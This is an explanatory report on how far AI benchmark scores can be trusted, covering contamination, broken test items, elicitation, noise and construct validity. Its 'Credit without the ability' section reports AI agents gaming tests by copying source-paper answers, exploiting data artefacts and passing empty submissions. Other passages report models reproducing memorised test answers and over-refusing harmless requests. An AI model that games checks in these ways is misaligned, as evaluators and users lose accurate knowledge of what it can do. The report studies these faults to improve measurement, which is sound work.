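Since the same models tend to do well on most benchmarks, tests of paid work might add little to a general score. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using data from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks count as economic: the leaderboard's version of GDPval, Terminal-Bench (work in a command-line interface), and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which agents hold conversations and use tools. The RLI is not among them.

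In one test, Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, then used factor analysis to see whether the four economic benchmarks form a group of their own. Under a rule fixed in advance, a factor counted only if it explained more variation than factors in random data of the same size usually do. Only one general factor qualified, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

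Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Describing each model with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. Something beyond the general score therefore helped to predict scores on the economic benchmarks.

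The two tests give different results because they have different thresholds. With only 96 configurations, random data can produce quite strong factors, so the second factor needed a strength of 1.57 to count, where 1 is the variation of a single benchmark, but it reached 0.91. The prediction test requires only a small, consistent improvement, which is much easier to detect in a sample of that size.

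The predictive result is also limited evidence about economic benchmarks specifically. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. This suggests that a single average misses general differences between models, such as unusual strength in coding, rather than a special ability for paid work. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the data still included the other three, which may have provided some of the useful information. The three factors' advantage also reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the economic scores less well.

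On this evidence, economic benchmarks mostly track the same general improvement as other tests. Listing them in a separate column is useful, but it doesn't prove that they measure a separate ability. Zhu compared benchmarks only with each other, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them predicts how well a model performs in an actual workplace.

### From deliverables to jobs

A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model can produce certain deliverables when someone else has specified them. For GDPval, these include many documents that companies pay professionals to write. This evidence is closer to the charter's definition than an exam score is, because the comparison is with a person who does the work for a living.

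Besides writing the quote, an account manager decides which enquiries deserve a reply, checks with colleagues whether the equipment is in stock, negotiates when the client objects to the price, and answers for the mistake if the figure is wrong. GDPval covers only the work done after someone has chosen the task and before anyone acts on the result. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even a model with near-perfect scores would change such jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

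Results from OSWorld 2.0 suggest that some of these missing parts are difficult for AI. The agents usually handled individual steps competently, but they lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and missed information that arrived during the task. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. These findings date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

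GDPval also covers only the digital part of each occupation. If digital tasks make up 60% of an occupation's work, a model that matched professionals on 74% of those tasks would match them on about 44% of the whole job. This estimate doesn't account for coordination or responsibility.

Mazeika and colleagues make the best case for a broader conclusion. A calculator automated one task, they argue, and people moved on to tasks it couldn't do. An AI system that could do all current remote work, without special training for the test, would probably need many of the general abilities that people use to learn new jobs, so it could do those new jobs too. This argument is reasonable for a system that can do all current remote work, but much weaker for one that completes 15.8% of a sample. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could score 100% on the RLI and still be worse than people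 at tutoring or project management, because the index excludes work that requires interacting with a client or working in a team.

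## Errors that separate a score from the ability tested

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of AI programming, and to use a harder test called SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew the advice because it had come to believe about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some faults caused correct programs to fail, and others let incomplete programs pass. Both kinds of error are common in AI testing, and a reader can't detect them from the score alone.

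### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers gather much of that data from the public web, so a question posted there may end up in it along with the answer. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code as it was before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. The benchmark was particularly exposed to contamination because the original repairs and the release notes that describe them are public.

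OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the bug report didn't explicitly mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included memorized information about roughly which software version had introduced it.

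OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, with 15 turns to find out what each had memorised. Because GPT-5 had been given the official repairs, a separate AI judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models had memorised some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one official repair when given little more than the problem's identification number.

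This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the test's 500 problems, but OpenAI doesn't say how many each model remembered, so the effect on scores is uncertain. If GPT-5.2 solved those 31 problems, and no others, from memory, contamination raised its score by 6.2 points. That is slightly more than the best score on the test had risen in the previous six months, when it went from 74.9% to 80.9%.

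To measure the effect directly, a tester has to compare questions the model may have seen with similar ones it can't have seen. She can alter the originals, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem. A model that still gives the original answer was relying on memory. She can also write a new test using the same method as the original. Older models, trained before either test existed, should score about the same on both if the tests are equally hard.

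A drop in score between two versions of a test is hard to interpret without checking that they are equally difficult. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorization of known vulnerabilities could explain much of the 61-point difference, but so could harder tasks.

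Another method is to keep some questions or answers from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and received the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in its first three tiers of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. But on Tier 4, the hardest, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't have.

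Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. The 10-point gap on the first three tiers has a 95% range of roughly −5 to 25 points, so this comparison could easily miss moderate contamination.

Test-makers can also try to prevent contamination. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind a password and marking them with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find the files and exclude them from training. It also favours privately written questions, such as those in GDPval. But testing a company's models usually requires sending even private questions to its servers.

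### Faulty questions and unfair tests

OpenAI also audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

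Problems that a strong model often fails are more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no honest repair could pass any of those 82 and all the other problems were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so even much better programming could hardly have raised their scores.

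The audit covered only problems that o3 failed. It would therefore also have missed most problems whose tests accept bad repairs, because o3 would usually have passed them.

For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI first ran an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of the flagged tasks as broken, and that human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken in a second review. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

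| Test | What the reviewers examined | Items with faults | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | All four tiers | 147 | 42% of 350 |

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure is odd because it means about 587 passes, and the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. At least 105 passes must therefore have come from tasks they considered broken. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which would make the tasks easier to pass. Even if all of these were passed, at least 36 passes came from tasks whose main fault should have made them harder.

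The model may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or remembered them. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Professional mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems, but many still contained errors. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

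Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to about 72.5% after the corrections, while the models' rankings stayed broadly the same. The corrections can't quite explain the whole rise. A score of 35% on the original 48 scored problems is 17 correct answers. If GPT-5.5 kept all 17 and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%, so at least a little of the gain must have come from a luckier run or different settings. The errors did little harm to the ranking of models, but they would have badly misled anyone who used the old version to judge how much of research-level mathematics AI could do.

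### Credit without the ability

A test can have sound questions and still give credit for the wrong skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a test of AI agents into four parts: environment, information flow, scoring and verification. In a school exam, the environment is the room and everything in it, the information flow is what the pupils can see and hear, scoring is the mark scheme, and verification is the evidence that the pupils did the work themselves.

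Each part of a test can let a system score points without the ability the test is meant to measure. If the environment contains the reference solution, an agent can copy it. If the information flow includes detailed feedback after every attempt, the agent can adjust its answer until the score is high, without understanding why. Scoring can fail even if the agent does nothing; one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. Verification should catch these errors, for example by checking what the agent did and what it submitted.

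Some shortcuts look like ordinary good work. One test asked for a method to infer from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. Shao and colleagues use the term "Mislead gap" for the difference between the score with a shortcut and the score without it. In the five cases where they could calculate the gap, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five had a known shortcut, so the range doesn't show how inflated agent benchmark scores are on average.

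To check how often agents earn credit through shortcuts, Shao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. For a run to count, the judge had to find evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the shortcut earned credit, although an empty submission that passed could count without the second step. On Frontier Science, a test meant to require independent scientific reasoning, 67% of the 494 successful runs met this standard. In most of these, the agent had found the question's source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the others.

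When an agent looks up a published answer, as a sensible researcher would, its score reflects skill at searching. The agent could still fail on a question nobody has answered yet.

The judge was fairly reliable. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, so the 67% may be too low. The rates for other benchmarks were much lower, at most 22% except in one small set of 36 runs. Five of the sets consisted of runs chosen because they looked suspicious, so their rates can't be generalized to whole benchmarks. Five others had no cases, but four of these were internal test suites that outsiders can't inspect.

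Shao and colleagues propose a fix for each fault. Test-makers can disguise the source of a question, keep the grading files out of the agent's reach, vary how they generate data, limit feedback, and reset everything between runs. Test-makers should repeat the audit for each new generation of models, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

An easier check is to test an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which such an agent passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. If a real model passes those same tasks and scores 50% overall, it has passed only 19% of the tasks that require action (12 of every 62).

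### Too little effort, or too much

Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can change a score by as much as a new model does. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example. The computing budget also affects scores. Artificial Analysis lists Astra at 43 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest reasoning effort, with 3.1 minutes per task, and at 57 at the highest, with 19.2 minutes. Medium effort achieves most of that gain, with a score of 52 in 6.6 minutes. Whether a rival model with a score of 50 ranks above or below Astra therefore depends on which setting the tester chose.

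An ability can look absent because the test setup failed to draw it out, a problem known as weak elicitation. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled many runs of several models on FrontierMath to see which problems at least one of them could solve. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, added 14. It couldn't look up the answers, because the problems aren't public, but it could find relevant mathematics and adapt it. A tester who had used only models without search would have concluded that those 14 problems were beyond current AI.

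One remedy is to give every model the same set-up. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran all models with one simple harness that offers only a command line. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, this makes the ranking fairer but may underestimate models that work better with other tools. Testers need to tune the set-up to a model to find out what it can do at its best, but then they can't tell how much of its lead comes from the tuning. Publishing both results, with the budget for each, would allow a fairer ranking and also show what each model can do at its best.

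### Luck, and mistakes that add up

If a model has an even chance of solving each of 48 problems, its score on a single run will typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points. Averaging nine runs reduces this to about 2.4 points. But extra runs can't make up for a small number of problems. A model that always solves the same 24 problems and never the other 24 will score exactly 50% every time, yet it could easily score 43% or 57% on a different 48 problems of the same kind.

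Record scores on small tests mean little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on 48 problems, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but that the lead was not statistically significant.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the result. If it notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes, then

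P(success) = (1 − 0.02(1 − *r*))¹⁰⁰.

Of three models that make mistakes at the same rate, one that never repairs them succeeds 13% of the time, one that repairs half succeeds 37% of the time, and one that repairs nine-tenths succeeds 82% of the time. A large rise in the score can therefore come entirely from better checking.

Faults in the testing software accumulate in the same way. If the software loses one reply in 500 and the model can't recover, even a perfect model would fail 18% of its 100-step runs. CAIS, for example, found and fixed several problems in its testing software during its first large runs on SWE-bench Pro.

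Customer-service tests add another source of variation because a language model often plays the customer. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulated customer. Repeating the test with the same simulator would not reveal this error. In the same experiment, agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with real users.

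Graders can also disagree, and raw agreement can make them look more reliable than they are, as with the Remote Labor Index. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The sample was hand-picked, so the share across the field may differ.

Caban combines the quality of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading in a single bound:

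overall validity ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃.

In an invented example, the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, leaving at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and none of the benchmarks he examined had enough published information to estimate the third factor. The formula shows why checking only one stage isn't enough, but it can't be used to correct an actual score. Errors can also partly cancel out in an average, for example when some tasks are too strict and others too lenient, even though both kinds give wrong results.

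### FrontierMath Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%.

| Date | Best model in the source | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
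| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump from 38% to 88% coincides with the change of version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, a model that solved every original problem would have scored only 62%, so no model could have reached 97.6% honestly. But the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise over the whole period, because a model that solved two or three of the original problems also failed most of the problems without errors.

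Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, so the official score covers 41. Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41, and Fable 5's 88% is 36. If Astra solved everything Fable 5 did plus four more, the two models differ on only four problems. When two equally good models differ on four problems, the same model solves all four about one time in eight. Because Astra missed only one problem, the test has almost no room to show that a future model is better.

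A saturated test is still useful in other ways. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can solve very hard problems when the answer is a number or formula that a program can check. Testers can keep using the same problems to see how cheaply a model solves them, whether a smaller model has caught up, or whether an update has made a model worse.

A score on one ability is weak evidence about others, even closely related ones. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists Astra first on an index of mathematics benchmarks in September, with 170, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test that required full proofs, which mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade. The graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and some answers were close to the limit of what they would accept.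 A test where each answer is a single correct number avoids this problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a harder successor made up of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Models could not have memorised the solutions, because none existed, and Lean rejects flawed proofs. However, Epoch AI cautions that the translations of the conjectures into Lean may contain errors, so a model could prove a statement that differs from the one mathematicians care about.

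### The August 2026 audit of progress evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa checked whether data on training compute and ability existed for the same systems, whether scores remained comparable when a test changed, and how many independent groups had produced the results.

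Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so forecasters have only seven data points, none from 2026, for relating compute to ability. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no compute estimate.

Costa then compared seven models' horizons on METR's original suite and on Time Horizon 1.1. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% range from barely more than a doubling to a 2.6-fold increase. The 2.3-fold estimate fits the steeper trend METR reported for the new suite. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models tested on both suites, if the data were as noisy as they are now.

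A similar comparison looked at MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On one common statistical scale, six models' scores were about as spread out on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, but in raw percentages they were 31% more spread out. As with the ECI, a claim that progress has sped up therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

Finally, 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit, or 73%, came from METR. They share tasks and methods, so a flaw in those could affect all 52. But this percentage depends heavily on what Costa chose to include. Costa originally selected the systems to study computing power and ability, and acknowledges that the sample is not a census. The scores behind Ho and colleagues' index show that the public record is much broader than the audit suggests. The missing compute figures are harder to attribute to Costa's selection, because closed developers decide what to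 publish. Costa's remedy for changing tests is more practical. Testers would run a planned set of models, from weak to strong, on both the old and new versions before retiring the old one.

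## When a test score supports a claim about general ability

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test with no leaked questions, no mistakes in the answer key and no loopholes. The model answered 90% of those questions correctly, but a tester needs more evidence to conclude that it has the ability named in the test's title, or that it would do well at anything else.

### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can measure intelligence or anxiety directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in a 1955 paper. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's rule that a test needs construct validation when people treat it as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined", meaning that no measuring procedure defines it. A test of medical knowledge needs such validation,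 but a typing test doesn't, because typing speed means the number of words typed per minute.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory that connects the quality a test is meant to measure to things people can observe. If a test measures medical knowledge, for example, students' scores should rise during medical school, and medical students should outscore law students. If such a prediction fails, something is wrong with either the test or the theory.

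Samuel Messick, another psychologist, later treated validity as a judgment about what a score means and how people use it, rather than as a property of the test. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists the kinds of evidence he drew on: the test's content, how people reach their answers, how the test's parts relate to each other, how scores relate to outside results, and the consequences of using the scores. On this view, the same test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

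Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply these ideas to AI benchmarks. Four of the kinds of evidence they describe matter most here, and a medical exam can illustrate them:

| Evidence | Technical name | What a tester would hope to find |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ability | Content validity | Questions from every branch of medicine |
| Agreement with other tests of it | Convergent validity | Models that do well on this exam also do well on other medical tests |
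| Separation from tests of other abilities | Discriminant validity | The exam ranks models differently from tests of reading or law |
| Prediction of outside results | Predictive validity | Models with higher scores give patients better advice |

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Reynolds cites an experiment by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. The models' sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, much as theory predicts, but the questionnaires failed to predict the models' behavior. When Jung and colleagues ranked the models by how they behaved in matching practical tasks, the order was the reverse of the questionnaire ranking for both sexism and racism.

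### From a medical exam to patients

When a model passes a medical licensing exam, people may conclude that it could treat patients. That conclusion depends on three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It would pass similar exams | Results on new papers, including unfamiliar types of question and reworded versions of old ones |
| It has medical knowledge | Broad coverage, agreement with different kinds of medical test, and checks that it isn't relying on some other skill |
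| It could treat patients | Results with real patients, in the conditions where it would work |

The first inference is the easiest to test, but a stable overall score isn't quite enough to support it. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the model's average score changed by less than one percentage point because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. A model could therefore pass both versions of a medical exam yet change its answer about a patient because he mentioned his holiday.

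The second inference requires the tester to decide what "medical knowledge" means. It could mean recalling facts, applying them to a case, or knowing which are out of date. She can then test the same knowledge in other formats, for instance by asking the model to find the error in a textbook paragraph. She can also check for other explanations by showing the model only the answer options. If it still scores well without the questions, it is partly relying on skill at multiple-choice tests.

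The third inference goes furthest beyond the exam. An exam question usually describes the relevant symptoms and test results. In a clinic, a patient may say only that he feels "a bit off", and someone has to find out the rest, decide which tests to order, and notice a week later if the treatment isn't working. Adding more exam questions of the same kind would not test whether a model can do this.

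Passing a medical exam is much better evidence that a human graduate can practise medicine than that an AI system can, though it isn't proof for either. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, remember last week's patient, see that someone is having trouble breathing, and ask for help. The graduate's teachers have also watched her with patients. The examiners can therefore assume she has many of the abilities she needs and use the exam to test those most in doubt.

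A graduate and a model can pass the same exam and still differ greatly in how likely they are to be able to treat patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that treating patients requires the knowledge in the exam and four other abilities, all independent of one another, and that a candidate who passes is 95% likely to have the knowledge. If a graduate is 99% likely to have each of the other abilities, the chance that she has all five is 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or 91%. If a model is only 70% likely to have each, the chance is 0.95 × 0.7⁴, or 23%.

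The presumption is plausible for people, but it can easily fail for models. On *A Definition of AGI*'s battery, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage but nine out of ten for general knowledge, a combination that would be extraordinary in a medical graduate. Even the earlier inferences rely on human limits. Few people could memorise the answers to many thousands of exam questions without learning some medicine, and a person who knows an answer will usually still know it when the wording changes. Bean and colleagues note that human exams seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, although language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording.

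The model may still be able to treat patients. It may have all four other abilities, but the exam didn't test them.

### How researchers choose what to test

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark makers supply this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. Then 29 experts examined those papers and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

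Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all papers had a definition that experts widely agree on. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

Benchmark developers often chose questions based on what was available. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenient existing data, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined set of possible questions. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

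Questions chosen for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known problem set, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less sure that its scores are evidence of logical reasoning. The problems also require reading and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could reflect a weakness in any of the three skills. A claim about logical reasoning therefore needs evidence that a claim about school mathematics doesn't.

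These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and its coverage ends before GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Branford and Kraft go further and conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That is too strong, because a test may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, although users then have to check its validity themselves.

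### Same label, different ability

A user can make one such check by comparing many benchmarks with each other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured. Seventeen had capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 had safety labels, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests. Desai and colleagues left out four saturated benchmarks and four on which formatting had distorted the results. They ranked the models on each of the other 48 and measured how closely each pair of rankings agreed.

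If the labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less. Capability tests with the same label did rank models similarly, but tests with different labels often agreed just as closely, though summarization was an exception.

The answers to individual questions gave a similar result. For each pair of tests, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and used an item response model to predict which of them were correct, assuming either one ability shared by both tests or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by an average of only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. If anything, two reasoning tests were slightly harder to treat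 as one ability than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

One of the benchmarks in the medical example, MedQA, uses questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Its makers write that these exams assess doctors' professional knowledge and clinical decision-making, while Desai and colleagues label it a knowledge test. If knowledge tests and reasoning tests rank models in nearly the same order, a model's rank on MedQA can't show whether the test measures knowledge or reasoning.

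Knowledge and reasoning may still be different things in a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the common factor in models' scores before comparing tests. Their set-up may also have blurred the difference. On multiple-choice tests, including one from a law-school admission exam, models normally had room for only a few words, so most couldn't write out their reasoning before answering.

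The method can detect a strong separation between abilities. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, so a good score on refusal usually goes with a bad score on "over-refusal". For pairs of tests with these two labels, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels. But two abilities are easy to tell apart when models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other, so this result doesn't prove that the method would detect a subtler difference between knowledge and reasoning.

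The safety tests had the opposite problem, in that rankings on tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because a word such as "bias" covers several things that need not occur together. Even so, a model that does well on one bias test may do badly on another, so a company that reports only one of them leaves out a lot of relevant information.

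BBQ, the bias test that companies most often report, may not measure bias. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

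A shared format can matter more than a shared subject to how closely two tests' rankings agree. Desai and colleagues used both to predict this agreement among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and format had about twice the effect of subject (0.275 against 0.138). Two medical exams may therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice. To find out how much of the agreement comes from medicine, a tester would have to compare the exams with medical tests in other formats.

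### Sound results that don't add up

A model that does well on a medical exam may still write faulty treatment plans, so a hospital might have doctors check them. Suppose one study finds that models with higher exam scores write fewer faulty plans, and a second finds that doctors catch 90% of faulty plans. These two findings may not be enough to predict how many faulty plans will reach patients.

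Reynolds argues that a chain of two inferences isn't necessarily well supported just because each inference is. One requirement is that the outcome of one study is the starting point of the other, with the same system, kinds of cases, working conditions, measure of success and period of time. A study of a bare language model and a study of a hospital product that can search patient records may both be about "medical AI", but they don't meet this requirement because they test different systems.

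Even if everything matches, the combined prediction can be wrong. Let *B* be a model's benchmark score, *D* the quality of its draft plan, and *Z* the quality of the plan after a doctor has checked it. Then

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*), summed over the possible values of *D*.

The first study gives P(*D* | *B*), how often a model with a given score writes a faulty plan. The second gives P(*Z* | *D*), how often doctors catch a faulty plan in general. The formula requires P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), how often they catch a faulty plan from a model with that score. The last two probabilities are equal only if, among faulty plans, the model's score is unrelated to how often doctors catch them.

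Reynolds illustrates the problem with legal research. Here is a medical version with invented numbers, for 100 plans from each of two models:

| | Higher exam score | Lower exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 10 | 40 |
| Faulty plans the doctors catch | 5 | 40 |
| Prediction of faults left, at a 90% catch rate | 1 | 4 |
| Faults actually left | 5 | 0 |

The doctors catch 45 of the 50 faulty plans, so the 90% figure is correct, and the model with the higher exam score writes fewer faulty plans. But doctors often miss that model's mistakes, which are omissions in fluent, convincing plans, while the weaker model makes obvious errors. The combined prediction therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, although both studies are accurate.

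Something like the first kind of failure has already happened in law. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools were built to look up trusted sources, but the companies had not measured what the tools wrote. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

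The hospital could instead count the faults left in the final plans. If there were very few, that would support using this system in this hospital with these checks, whatever its exam score. It wouldn't confirm that the exam predicts good treatment, because one system has only one exam score. To test that, the hospital would need to compare several systems with different scores on the same patients' cases.

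### Can a finite set of tests show generality?

Inferring general ability from a test score requires much more extrapolation than inferring performance in a clinic from an exam score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can support a claim about general ability. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

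Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt "to map the entire world of objects". They reply that any such collection is specific, finite and tied to the context in which people made it. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they focus on claims about a single broad skill, such as vision or language, rather than AGI. If their argument holds for those claims, it should apply even more strongly to claims about AGI.

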